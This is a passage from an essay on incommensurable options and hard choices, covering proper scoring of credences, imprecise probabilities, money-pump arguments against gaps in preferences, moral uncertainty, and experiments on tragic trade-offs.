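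Both flat statements overclaim, since each presents as certain something she thinks is probably false. The declaration does worse here only because she finds it less likely. If her credence were 0.4 in incommensurability and 0.3 in staying, the two statements' figures would swap.

The candid report does best whatever her credences are, because the Brier score is strictly proper. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) gives the standard definition, on which a score is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities, and nothing else, gives the best expected result. A little algebra shows why the Brier score has this property. If her credences are c₁, c₂ and c₃ and she reports r₁, r₂ and r₃, then:

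expected loss = (1 − c₁² − c₂² − c₃²) + (r₁ − c₁)² + (r₂ − c₂)² + (r₃ − c₃)²

The part in the first brackets is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66. It measures how uncertain she is, and her report can't change it. The other terms measure how far her report departs from her credences, and they are all zero only when she reports those credences. If she reports "staying is better", they add 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54, which brings the total to 1.2.

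People who are nearly certain can reasonably leave out the numbers, because a flat statement then does little harm. If she had a credence of 0.95 in incommensurability and 0.025 in each of the other claims, the formula would give a flat declaration an expected loss of 0.10, against about 0.096 for the full list. With her original credences, saying "I have no idea", if that means a third for each claim, would have an expected loss of 0.667. This is barely worse than 0.66, so the student learns little more from her three numbers than from "I have no idea", and they are useful mainly because they stop him from thinking that she knows which claim is true.

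In conversation she could say, "My best guess is that you should stay, but I think there's only a four in ten chance that staying is better. It's about equally likely that going is better or that there's no ranking." This takes hardly longer to say than either flat statement.

The method has limits. A different strictly proper score would give different numbers, although honest reporting would still have the lowest expected loss. All such scores work only if exactly one of the three claims is true, so they fail if vagueness about which course is better leaves some claims neither true nor false. Most importantly, the adviser calculated her expected losses from her own credences, so the result shows that she should report those credences but not that they are any good. By the same calculation, a man who is 99% sure that everyone should always obey his father should report 99%.

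### Checking credences when no outcome arrives

A weather forecaster can check whether her credences are good. If she often forecasts a 60% chance of rain, she can look back and see whether it rained on about 60% of those days. To do the same, the student's adviser would have to collect all the cases where she gave incommensurability a credence of 0.3 and check whether the options were incommensurable in about 30% of them. Nobody can ever check that, so people have to use substitutes, some much better than others.

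One is what a person thinks later, after more reflection. This is a good way to test whether a judgement was hasty. If the adviser says she is 80% sure she'll hold the same view in a week, she can check, and someone who makes many such predictions can learn how stable her judgements are. The test works less well over years, because the choice itself may change what a person values. A student who stayed may come to value the life he had with his mother, and one who went may come to value the war he fought, so each may sincerely report that he chose the better course. Luck may also sway their judgements, since a student who got stuck in Spain will probably think worse of leaving than one who reached England.

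Agreement among experts is easier to collect. An adviser could predict what a panel of philosophers would say about a case and then ask them, but this would test only how well she predicts philosophers. They may have read the same books and share the same mistakes, and they disagree about the basic question of incommensurability. Wang says that only a minority hold that hard choices are merely a matter of ignorance. An adviser could correctly predict that few philosophers would hold this view, even if the view were true. Agreement is better evidence when the experts reached their views separately and have often changed their minds in response to arguments.

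Consistency has one real advantage, which is that nobody needs to know the truth to check it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if a person's credences break the rules of probability, some other set of credences would get a better Brier score whatever happened. Suppose that the adviser carelessly gives 0.5 to staying, 0.4 to going and 0.3 to incommensurability. These add up to 1.2, although only one of the claims can be true. If she lowers each by about 0.067, so that they add up to 1, her loss falls by about 0.013 in every case:

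| What is true | Loss with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 | Loss with 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying is better | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Going is better | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| They are incommensurable | 0.900 | 0.887 |

She can therefore be sure that she has improved without learning anything about the student. She can also check whether she treats similar cases alike and whether rewording a case changes her answer. But consistency doesn't show which of two conflicting judgements she should give up, and a person can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong, like an official who always gives cyclists' lives no weight.

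The best substitute is to test the factual parts of the question, because those do have outcomes. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the route through Spain is closed. If it is closed, she is sure that the student should stay. If it is open, she thinks it equally likely that going is better and that the options are incommensurable. Her credences are then:

staying is better: 0.4

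going is better: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

incommensurable: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

These are the same three numbers as before, but now their sources are clear. Her credence in staying rests entirely on a prediction about a border, and anyone with a record of such crossings can check how good her past predictions of that kind have been. If she finds out whether the route is open before she reports, her expected loss falls from 0.66 to 0.30, because she will be certain if it is closed and evenly divided between two claims if it is open. The remaining 0.30 comes from the moral question, which information about the route can't settle. A good record on routes doesn't show that she is a good judge of what a son owes his mother, so she should tell the student how much of her uncertainty is about the route and how much is about the moral question.

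Where outcomes do exist, a bad score can still be misleading. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), a study of a medical diagnosis system, points out that a disease without clear-cut symptoms forces experts to give many probabilities near 0.5, which inevitably score poorly. The experts may have done as well as anyone could. The same would apply to an adviser whose clients bring her only their hardest decisions, so her record is best compared with other people's on the same cases.

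### Whether a range would be more honest

The adviser may feel that 0.4 is too precise and that she should say "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5", which would be an imprecise credence. The philosopher James Joyce defended such credences with an example that Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, calls the mystery coin. We know only that this coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Many people would give heads a credence of 0.5, as they would for a fair coin. Joyce thought this irresponsible, because it treats the coin as if there were some reason to rule out other chances. He held that the evidence requires a credence covering the whole range.

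However, ranges are easy to abuse. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen falls between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A forecaster who says "between 0.5 and 0.7" on ten days is calibrated if it rains on five, six or seven of them. But one who says "between 0 and 1" every day is calibrated however often it rains. Someone who wants informative forecasts therefore needs a score that penalises forecasters for giving ranges wider or narrower than their actual beliefs.

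*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) proved that no single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. Whatever the score, some forecasters with imprecise credences will lack a clear incentive to report them truthfully. This doesn't show that imprecise credences are irrational, since a person may have good reason to hold a belief that no score rewards her for reporting.

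Schoenfield asked the further question of whether the aim of being accurate could ever require a range. Her argument about the coin goes as follows:

1. Suppose that accuracy is a number from 0 to 1, and that some range of credences in heads has accuracy r if the coin lands heads.
2. The accuracy of a single credence changes smoothly from 0 to 1 as the credence rises, so some single credence also has accuracy r if the coin lands heads.
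3. If that credence and the range differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one of them would be more accurate on tails and no less accurate on heads.
4. Evidence can't require people to hold a credence that another beats in this way. But Joyce's view implies that for any range, and for any single credence, some evidence requires it.
5. So the two are equally accurate on tails as well.

For every range, therefore, some single number is exactly as accurate however the coin lands, so accuracy alone can't require anyone to hold the range. A defender of ranges might deny that accuracy is a number. Schoenfield replies that even then, under a further assumption about symmetry, a range centred on 0.5 is never more accurate than 0.5. It is never less accurate either, so people who say that ranges are merely allowed would have no accuracy-based reason to insist on a credence of 0.5 even for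 a coin they knew to be fair.

She concludes that if imprecise credences are ever rational, something besides accuracy must make them so. She doesn't think this obliges anyone to have a credence of exactly 0.63451 in the result of an election, because it may sometimes be indeterminate what a person's credence is. By contrast, *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some ways of measuring accuracy do recommend imprecise credences, but only when combined with particular rules for making decisions.

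A person with a single credence can also express much of what Joyce wanted. If each coin landed heads nine times in ten tosses, she would keep her credence of 0.5 for the fair coin and raise it sharply for the mystery coin. The adviser could similarly say, "I'd put it at 0.4, but one good conversation could change my mind."

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) look for a way around the impossibility result. They trace the problem to indecision. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 often can't say which of two reports will score better, because one does better if the chance is 0.6 and the other if it is 0.8. They suggest that the person using the forecast tell her how he turns a range into a decision. But if she knows that he always takes the midpoint, she can report 0.7, and he'll do what he would have done on hearing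 the full range. They therefore propose that he tell her only the odds of each rule beforehand, then choose one at random after she reports. Reporting 0.7 will then serve him badly whenever the rule leans towards one end of the range, and only the true range does best on average.

This works in theory, but it assumes that the forecaster judges her own prospects by whichever rule the student draws. Her reward is also a share of what his decision earns, so two reports that lead him to make the same choice earn her the same amount. He can only stay or go, and he would respond to many different ranges in the same way.

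In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary scores such as Brier's and ask which single forecasts someone with several probabilities could reasonably give. Suppose one expert puts the chance of rain at 0.2, another puts it at 0.8, and a forecaster takes only those two numbers seriously. Levi's rule allows any option that is best on at least one evaluation, so she may forecast 0.2 or 0.8, and a list of her acceptable forecasts reproduces her beliefs exactly. Under Sen's rule of maximality, she may also give any number in between, because no other forecast has a better expected score under both probabilities. If she guards against the worst expected score, she will say 0.5 and reveal neither expert's opinion.

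None of these methods is ready for everyday use. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), a paper on image-sorting software, describes the closest work as mainly theoretical and without a fully operational procedure. The methods also all need an outcome that someone can observe, such as whether it rained, so they could help the adviser give an honest range for the chance of getting through Spain, but not for the chance that no ranking exists.

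An imprecise belief about an ordinary fact can also look just like incommensurability. Suppose everyone accepts that staying is worth 6, and that going is worth 10 if the student reaches England and nothing if he doesn't. If his chance of getting through is between 0.5 and 0.7, going is worth between 5 and 7. Neither option is better across the whole range, and that is still true if the value of staying rises to 6.2. The pair therefore passes the small improvement test, although the values share a common scale and have no gaps. An adviser who gives the student a range should tell him what it is a range of. If it is his chance of getting through Spain, he may be able to narrow it by talking to someone who has made the crossing.

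## Whether choices stay consistent when the ranking has gaps

Many people face the same pair of options several times. A clarinettist who decides at 22 that music and law are incommensurable may get an offer from a law firm at 30 and another from an orchestra at 35. If neither career is better, she may accept each offer, and a series of such choices can leave her worse off than if she had never switched.

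Critics take this as a sign that something is wrong with gaps in a ranking. Similar trouble arises when people are unsure how their choices will turn out or which moral theory is correct. An adviser who tells a client "neither is better, so take whichever you like" should know when that advice can do harm.

### Trading down

Call the musical career C and the legal career L, as before, and let C− be the same musical career at a slightly lower salary. C is better than C−, but L is incommensurable with both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what can happen next:

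1. She swaps C for L, which seems permissible because L isn't worse.
2. Some years later she swaps L for C−, which seems permissible for the same reason.
3. Someone offers to exchange C− for C in return for a small fee. C is better, so she pays.

She now has the career she started with and less money, although no single step looks like a mistake.

Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. The classic version uses a circle of preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson imagines a new professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has his original contract and $60 less, and he still wants to trade.

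The clarinettist is in a better position than the professor, who prefers each new contract to the one he holds and so wants every trade. She could just as reasonably have refused the first two swaps. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the person to go along with it at every step. Hers isn't forcing, and a swindler couldn't rely on it because she might take the legal career and keep it.

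The encyclopedia gives one answer, associated with Nien-hê Hsieh, to what should stop the clarinettist from trading down. Someone who keeps switching between law and music isn't really pursuing either, so if either career is better than none, the reasons for having one are also reasons to stop switching. This works for careers, but a collector can swap one painting for another without spoiling either. If his paintings are incommensurable, he can trade down just as she did.

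Chang's answer is commitment, which would give the clarinettist a further reason to stay in law when C− comes along. That doesn't protect someone who took the law job without committing herself to it. Gustafsson also objects more generally to escapes in which people revise their preferences. He argues that if a person can avoid losing money only by changing her preferences, her original preferences still look irrational. Chang could reply that the clarinettist isn't correcting a mistake, because before she committed herself there was no correct preference for her to have.

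Broome suggested in 2000 that in choosing law over music, the clarinettist also chose it over any less attractive career in music. When C− turns up, she has already decided against it, so she should stay in law, and this doesn't require any new reason. She may change her mind if she repudiates her earlier decision. She will then be worse off than she could have been, but Broome denies that this alone makes her irrational. Endorsing both decisions at the same time would be puzzling.

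Someone who declares the careers incommensurable thinks that L was a permissible choice over C and that C− is a permissible choice over L, but she needn't think it permissible to make both swaps. Similarly, if a guest may take either of the last two slices of cake, it doesn't follow that he may take both.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Broome's suggestion is close to what the discussion of the online essay *Why Not Subagents* calls the Caprice Rule, which is never to choose something worse than an option you have already turned down. The clarinettist turned down C when she took up law, so under this rule she must refuse C−, which is worse than C. She still doesn't rank law above C−, so her preferences remain incomplete, and the rule never makes her take an option she likes less than another one on offer.

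The rule works only if she also looks ahead. Suppose taking the law job would lead, a year later, to an offer of C+, a better-paid version of her musical career. If she stays with C because law isn't better, she follows the rule but ends up with C when she could have had C+. She can avoid this by thinking about whole sequences of choices before making the first one.

The rule may also make her history matter too much. Suppose two lawyers are offered C−. One turned down C fifteen years ago, and the other was never offered it. The rule forbids the first to accept but allows the second to, even though their present options are identical. If the first lawyer's life has changed a good deal since then, holding the old offer against her seems harsh, and Broome's version is more sensible because it lets her repudiate her earlier decision.

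Gustafsson thinks it is a mistake to consult one's history when choosing. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still ahead of a person affect what it is rational for her to choose. The clarinettist's earlier chance of having C is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. If he is right, nothing in her past can make it irrational to accept C−.

### A pump for careful people

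Gustafsson then constructs a pump that he thinks would exploit even someone who looks ahead. It relies on a principle of caution for cases where you can either stop now with a certain option or go on to a further choice. Under this principle, you should stop if you might rationally end up with something worse by going on and could not end up with anything better.

In a version with invented sums, the clarinettist has her musical career, and a swindler tells her in advance everything he will offer. None of the sums is large enough to settle the comparison between music and law.

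| Stage | She can stop with | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Music, less £100 | Go on to stage 2 |
| 2 | Music, less £200 | Go on to stage 3 |
| 3 | Law | Go on to stage 4 |
| 4 | Music, at no cost | Take law, less £100 |

She works backwards from the end:

- At stage 4 neither option is better, so she might rationally take either.
- At stage 3 she can have law. If she goes on, she might end up with law less £100, which is worse, or with music, which isn't better. Caution tells her to take law.
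- At stage 2 she therefore faces a choice between music less £200 and law. Neither is better, so she might take either.
- At stage 1 she can have music less £100. If she goes on, she might end up with music less £200, which is worse, or with law, which isn't better. Caution tells her to pay the £100.

She has paid £100 for a career she could have kept for nothing by refusing the first three offers. This time the pump is forcing, because she was required to pay. Gustafsson concludes that having any gaps in one's preferences is irrational, even for people who will never meet such a swindler, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet.

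The obvious reply is that she should plan to refuse the first three offers and then pick music. If she knows that she will stick to this plan, she has no reason to buy her way out at the start. Gustafsson's argument for caution is meant to cover even this case. Simplified, it runs:

1. If someone goes on to a further choice and ends up with a worse version of what she could have had, the sequence of choices was irrational.
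2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in it was irrational.
3. Her last choice wasn't, because nothing better was still available.
4. So going on was irrational.
5. Whether it was irrational to go on can't depend on what she in fact did afterwards.
6. So going on is irrational even if she then chooses well.

Step 3 is the weak point. If she planned to pick music and nothing has made her prefer to depart from the plan, many people would say her mistake was abandoning it. Gustafsson grants that his pump would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans unless they prefer not to, but he doesn't see why it would require that. She ruled out "law, less £100" only because she could have had law without losing the £100. By stage 4 she can't, so she no longer has that reason to rule it out.

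That is a fair question about stage 4 on its own, but rejecting plans also has an odd result. A woman who is sure she would pick music at the end has to pay £100 to avoid the choice, because the principle of caution requires it. Letting her remember what she turned down at stage 3 seems much less strange.

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for the argument against gaps and six for his argument against circular preferences. A reader who doubts any one of the ten can reject the conclusion. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley works through a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari, and argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that the small improvement test need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that it arguably does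 so only if the underlying ranking is complete.

The argument also matters in AI safety, where some researchers claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy axioms such as completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. These arguments don't prove that a swindler could exploit a system built to leave some options unranked and keep a record of what it has turned down.

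### Hare's coin

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduced a different problem, which arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the clarinettist has to choose between two schemes before a fair coin toss, and that a small rise in salary doesn't settle the comparison between the careers.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Law | Music |
| Sweetened | Music, with a small rise | Law, with a small rise |

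A simple argument favours the sweetened scheme. Both schemes give her an even chance of each career, but the sweetened one also guarantees a rise, and it shouldn't matter which side of the coin leads to which career. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the principle with money. One bet pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second bet pays more on tails, but nearly everyone would choose the first, since it offers an even chance of $4 or $2 instead of $3 or $1.

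The opposing argument is that she already knows the sweetened scheme won't give her anything better than the plain one would have. If the coin lands heads, she will get music with a rise instead of law, which isn't better. If it lands tails, she will get law with a rise instead of music, which isn't better either. If she were told how the coin would land, she would have no preference between the schemes, so it is hard to see why she must have one now.

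Hare thinks the chooser should take the sweetened scheme, while Schoenfield defended a version of the opposing principle in 2014. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports Hare's view even for outcomes that can't be compared at all. The encyclopedia reports little consensus, and there may be no answer that keeps everything people find attractive. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops an impossibility result, according to which no decision theory that allows such gaps can satisfy a handful of constraints that are each plausible on their own.

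In one of several replies to the second argument, Francis and Gustafsson point out that people shouldn't always copy the attitudes they would have with full information. Suppose one scheme gives the clarinettist a pay rise if a coin lands heads, another gives her the same rise if it lands tails, and her career is the same either way. She knows that once the coin has landed she will prefer whichever scheme pays the rise, but she should obviously be indifferent now.

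They also show what goes wrong if she treats a gap as though it counted for nothing on either side. Take three equally likely states and three schemes, with L+ for the legal career with a rise:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | L+ | C | L |
| Scheme 2 | L | L+ | C |
| Scheme 3 | C | L | L+ |

Scheme 1 is better than scheme 2 in state 1, and their results are incommensurable in the other two states. If she ignores the states where the results are incommensurable, scheme 1 wins overall. But by the same reasoning, scheme 2 beats scheme 3 because of state 2, and scheme 3 beats scheme 1 because of state 3. Her preferences would then be circular, like the professor's, and a dean could exploit them to charge her money.

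Their positive argument starts with outcomes that everyone can rank. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange but would rather have either than poison. A bet that gives her the apple on heads and poison on tails is exactly as good as one that does the reverse, and the same is true of the orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson use these two facts to show that she should also be indifferent about which side of the coin brings the apple and which the orange. They compare four bets on three equally likely states:

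| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Bet 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Bet 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Bet 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each bet differs from the one above it only by swapping the poison with a fruit, so she should be indifferent between the two, and therefore also between bet 1 and bet 4. Bets 1 and 4 have the same result in state 3 and differ only in which of the other states gives her the apple and which gives her the orange.

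If this reasoning applies to careers, the clarinettist should be indifferent between the plain scheme and a reversed one that gives her music on heads and law on tails. The sweetened scheme adds a rise to the reversed one however the coin lands, so it is better than the reversed scheme and therefore better than the plain one too.

The argument assumes that indifference carries over from one pair to the next, and that people comparing two bets can ignore states in which both have the same result. Francis and Gustafsson admit that the first assumption may be less compelling to someone who accepts gaps. But rejecting the argument means either giving up one of these assumptions or saying it matters which side of a fair coin brings an apple and which brings poison. The case for the sweetened scheme seems stronger.

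The school policies lead to the same answer. Suppose a coin decides between parental choice and the lottery, and the sweetened scheme reverses which side brings which but adds 0.2 to both scores of whichever policy the town gets. The average totals are:

| Weight on liberty | Plain | Sweetened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The sweetened scheme is better on every permissible weighting, although the outcome it produces after the toss may not be. An adviser can therefore truthfully say that neither policy is better than the other and that one gamble between them is better than another.

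People who can't rank the possible outcomes can sometimes still rank the options, even when only one option is a gamble. In an example from Francis and Gustafsson, one job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first package against either of the others and still sensibly prefer it to the gamble, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Likewise, officials who can't rank the possible results of two policies may still be able to rank the policies.

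The rule about options already turned down also allows some poor plans when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice the clarinettist faces. On heads, she chooses between law with a rise and music without one. On tails, she chooses between music with a rise and law without one. If she would take music on heads and law on tails, she has an even chance of each career and no chance of a rise. If she would do the opposite, she has the same chance of each career and is certain to get a rise. The rule allows both plans because she makes only one choice and never goes back to a worse version of something she refused. To avoid the poorer plan, she has to compare whole plans before the toss and then keep to the one she picked.

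### A little credence in a theory with gaps

People are often unsure which moral theory is true, and one popular proposal treats this like uncertainty about a coin. Each theory says how strongly there is reason to choose an option, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness. A person multiplies each theory's figure by her credence in that theory and adds up the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness. If she has a credence of 0.7 in a theory that favours A over B by 10, and 0.3 in one that favours B by 20, the expected difference is:

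0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 6 = 1

A wins narrowly, although the second theory considers the choice more important.

If one of the theories doesn't rank A against B, it gives no single figure to put into the sum. Even a small credence in that theory could then leave the options unranked overall, however strongly the other theories support one of them. For this reason, philosophers call incomparability infectious. William MacAskill pointed out the problem in 2013, and he discusses it with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

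How far the infection spreads depends on the size of the gap. Suppose one theory favours A by 10, and a second allows any difference from 50 against A to 50 in its favour. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected difference runs from

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14

A is ahead throughout the range, so A wins despite the gap. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the range runs from 8 − 10 = −2 to 8 + 10 = 18. This range includes both negative and positive values, so neither option wins throughout, and one theory's gap leaves the overall verdict incomplete.

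The change comes when her credence in the second theory reaches one sixth. If that theory's range extends by g in each direction, A wins only if the credence is below 10/(10 + g):

| How far the range extends each way | A wins if the credence in that theory is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 |
| Without limit | No credence above zero is low enough |

The last row is alarming because few people can honestly give zero credence to the view that some serious moral values are incommensurable. If that view always came with unlimited gaps, expected choiceworthiness could not settle any choice to which the view applied.

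But most believers in incommensurability allow that a large enough improvement would settle the comparison. In the school example, an improvement of more than 0.8 was enough. On Boot's view incommensurability spreads further, because he denies that incommensurable values have determinate weights, so his view may not provide any limits to put into the calculation. Anyone who declares two options incommensurable could therefore usefully say how large an improvement would change her mind.

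All these figures assume that the two theories share a scale, so that a difference of 10 in one means as much as a difference of 10 in the other. It is hard to say what would make this true. If one theory counts satisfied desires and the other counts broken promises, nothing in either theory fixes an exchange rate. Suppose each unit in the second theory is worth two in the first. Its range then runs from −100 to 100, and even at credences of 0.9 and 0.1 the expected difference runs from −1 to 19. A no longer wins, although neither theory's assessment of the options has changed.

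A tempting way to stop the infection is to enter a gap as zero, so that the second theory simply drops out of the comparison. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, A would then win by 8. But this treats incommensurable options as equal, and it can produce a circle. Suppose someone divides her credence evenly between two theories. One is austere and disapproves of high pay. It puts L ahead of C by 1, and C ahead of L+ by 1. The other puts L+ ahead of L by 10 and finds both incommensurable with C. With zeros for the gaps, her expected differences are:

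L over C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

C over L+: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

L+ over L: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4

She prefers L to C, C to L+ and L+ to L, so she is as easy to exploit as the professor.

A better response is to accept the gap and look for other reasons to choose between the options. When her credence is 0.8 that A is better and 0.2 that there is no ranking, she has none in a theory on which B is better. A is therefore permissible on both theories and B on only one. That seems a good reason to choose A, even though its expected choiceworthiness isn't higher throughout the range.

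This reason works only as a tiebreaker, because it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If she had a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours A by 1 and 0.4 in one that favours B by 100, A would be more likely to be permissible but would be a reckless choice. She also has to apply it once, to all the options together. If she applied it to one pair at a time in the example of the austere theory, she would end up in the same cycle as she did with the zeros.

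### Complete preferences about incomplete values

Gustafsson's argument is about preferences, whereas a declaration of incommensurability is about value. On his account, to have a preference between two options is to be disposed to rank them a certain way if one compared them. He compares this to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but has a method for working out any of them. A person could have such a method for ranking every pair of options and still believe that other people could reasonably use a different one.

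Suppose the town in the school example has parental choice (A) and reviews it using a weight of 0.4 on liberty. The lottery (B) wins by 5.8 to 5.0, so the town switches. Two years later, new councillors use a weight of 0.6. They can't bring back exactly A, but they can have A−, which scores 0.2 less on both liberty and equality. It beats the lottery by 5.8 to 5.2, so they switch again. Both reviews used permissible weights, but the town has exchanged A for A−, which is worse at every weight.

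This couldn't have happened if the councillors had kept to one weight. At 0.4 the town would have moved to the lottery and stayed there, and at 0.6 it would never have left A. Keeping to one weight also solves the problem with the coin tosses, because a plan that does worse than another on every weighting can't come first on any of them. So even if Gustafsson is right that preferences should be complete, the town can meet that requirement by choosing a permissible weight and sticking to it. It doesn't have to say that the weight is correct or that the resulting policy is better.

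The argument would count against declaring options incommensurable only with the further premise that people should prefer one option to another only if they believe it is better. Then anyone with complete preferences would need to believe in a complete ranking. On Rabinowicz's account, the premise is false, because reason permits preferring either of two options that are on a par. The premise also conflicts with ordinary life, where a woman can prefer living by the sea without thinking that her sister is wrong to prefer the mountains.

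A fixed weight has a drawback. At exactly 0.5 the two school policies tie, so the slightest improvement to either would decide the matter, even though it wouldn't make that policy better than the other. The council would have to keep qualifying its judgments with "on the weighting we adopted", and it could reasonably want to reconsider the weight when new people arrive or residents change their minds. Without fixing a weight, it can get much of the same protection by recording the policies it turns down and checking, before each change, that the new policy isn't a worse version of one it could have kept.

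## How people and AI models handle tragic trade-offs

The councillors and the clarinettist are invented, so their choices aren't evidence of how real people behave. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people make hard choices, how they judge others who make them, and what happens when people can postpone a choice. More recently, researchers have given some of the same tests to AI models. These experiments can show what people do when two serious values conflict, and whether a person's or model's statements about a choice match the choice itself. Because people hesitate for many reasons, the experiments can't show that two options lack a ranking.

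### Taboo, routine and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to compare it with ordinary, "secular" values such as money. Its examples include honour, love, justice and life. Psychologists use this idea to distinguish three kinds of trade-off.

| Kind of trade-off | What conflicts | Example |
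|---|---|---|
| Routine | Two secular values | A higher salary or a shorter commute |
| Taboo | A sacred value and a secular one | Safer working conditions or higher profits |
| Tragic | Two sacred values | Safer working conditions or less pollution |

These definitions depend on people's attitudes, which vary. In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling various things. Taboo sales, such as those of votes or human organs, produced far more outrage than routine ones (average scores of 4.48 and 2.68, respectively). Libertarians hardly objected to the taboo sales, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones.

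A tragic trade-off in this sense need not involve incommensurable options. Ashraf, who could save either Nineveh or a thousand people, may hold both sacred and still be sure that the people matter more. Tetlock and colleagues borrow Raz's idea that comparing some goods with money is incompatible with valuing them properly, but they add that people's choices may contradict the values they proclaim. For example, a hospital can announce that life is beyond price and still refuse to pay for an expensive drug.

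### How observers judge a quick decision

In their second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge Robert, a hospital administrator. In the tragic version, two boys aged five and six need a liver transplant, but only one liver is available. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny, the five-year-old, or on better equipment and salaries. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The researchers also varied what he chose, which made eight versions in all.

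Participants then rated how bad, foolish, unfair or disgusting his decision was, among other things. The researchers combined these ratings into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7:

| Trade-off | Robert decides quickly and easily | Robert decides slowly and with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants disapproved of long deliberation when Robert had to choose between a child's life and money. Even if he saved Johnny, outrage was higher when he had agonised over the decision (3.43) than when he had decided at once (1.51). But when he had to choose between two children's lives, participants disapproved of deciding quickly. Average outrage was almost the same whether he saved Johnny (3.72) or the other boy (3.81).

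The boys are equally sick and nearly the same age, so it is hard to see what Robert could learn by thinking longer. Participants still thought better of him when he took his time. They may have felt that a man who decides easily hasn't grasped that a child will die. That would be a sensible reaction, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, because it always varied Robert's speed and his sense of difficulty together. Participants might have thought equally well of an administrator who found the decision terrible and made it in five minutes.

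This result bears on honesty because someone who faces a tragic trade-off can gain approval by appearing to struggle, whatever he chooses and whether or not the struggle affects the choice. An official who has already decided therefore has a reason to wait a few days before announcing the decision, so that he appears to have struggled over it.

### What people find difficult

Tetlock and colleagues studied observers of such decisions, but in 2008 the psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner asked students at the University of Zurich to imagine making the decisions themselves. Each student in their first experiment received one taboo, one routine and one tragic scenario. In one tragic scenario, the president of a flood-damaged village has to choose between better flood protection and a training project for unemployed teenagers. The students rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 (very easy)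 to 7 (very difficult).

| | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (83 students) | 2.34 | 2.89 | 5.25 |
| Second experiment (130 students) | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.64 |

In both experiments, participants found tragic trade-offs the hardest and taboo ones the easiest. In the first, taboo trade-offs upset students slightly more than routine ones did, even though the students found the taboo ones easier. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that people use a sacred value as a shortcut, choosing the option that protects it without weighing anything else. This would work in a taboo trade-off, where only one option protects a sacred value, but not in a tragic one, where both do.

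A tragic trade-off can feel hard even when the options are commensurable, because the person choosing has never had to compare them. Someone who had never needed to weigh flood protection against job training would find the choice hard even if it had a correct answer.

### Whether people's compromises are consistent

Both sets of researchers asked about choices between two options, but many people choose something in between when they can. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 people how a country certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner, saving soldiers on both sides. In one example, killing 4 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers. The country could also bomb less, killing fewer civilians and saving fewer soldiers in about the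 same proportion.

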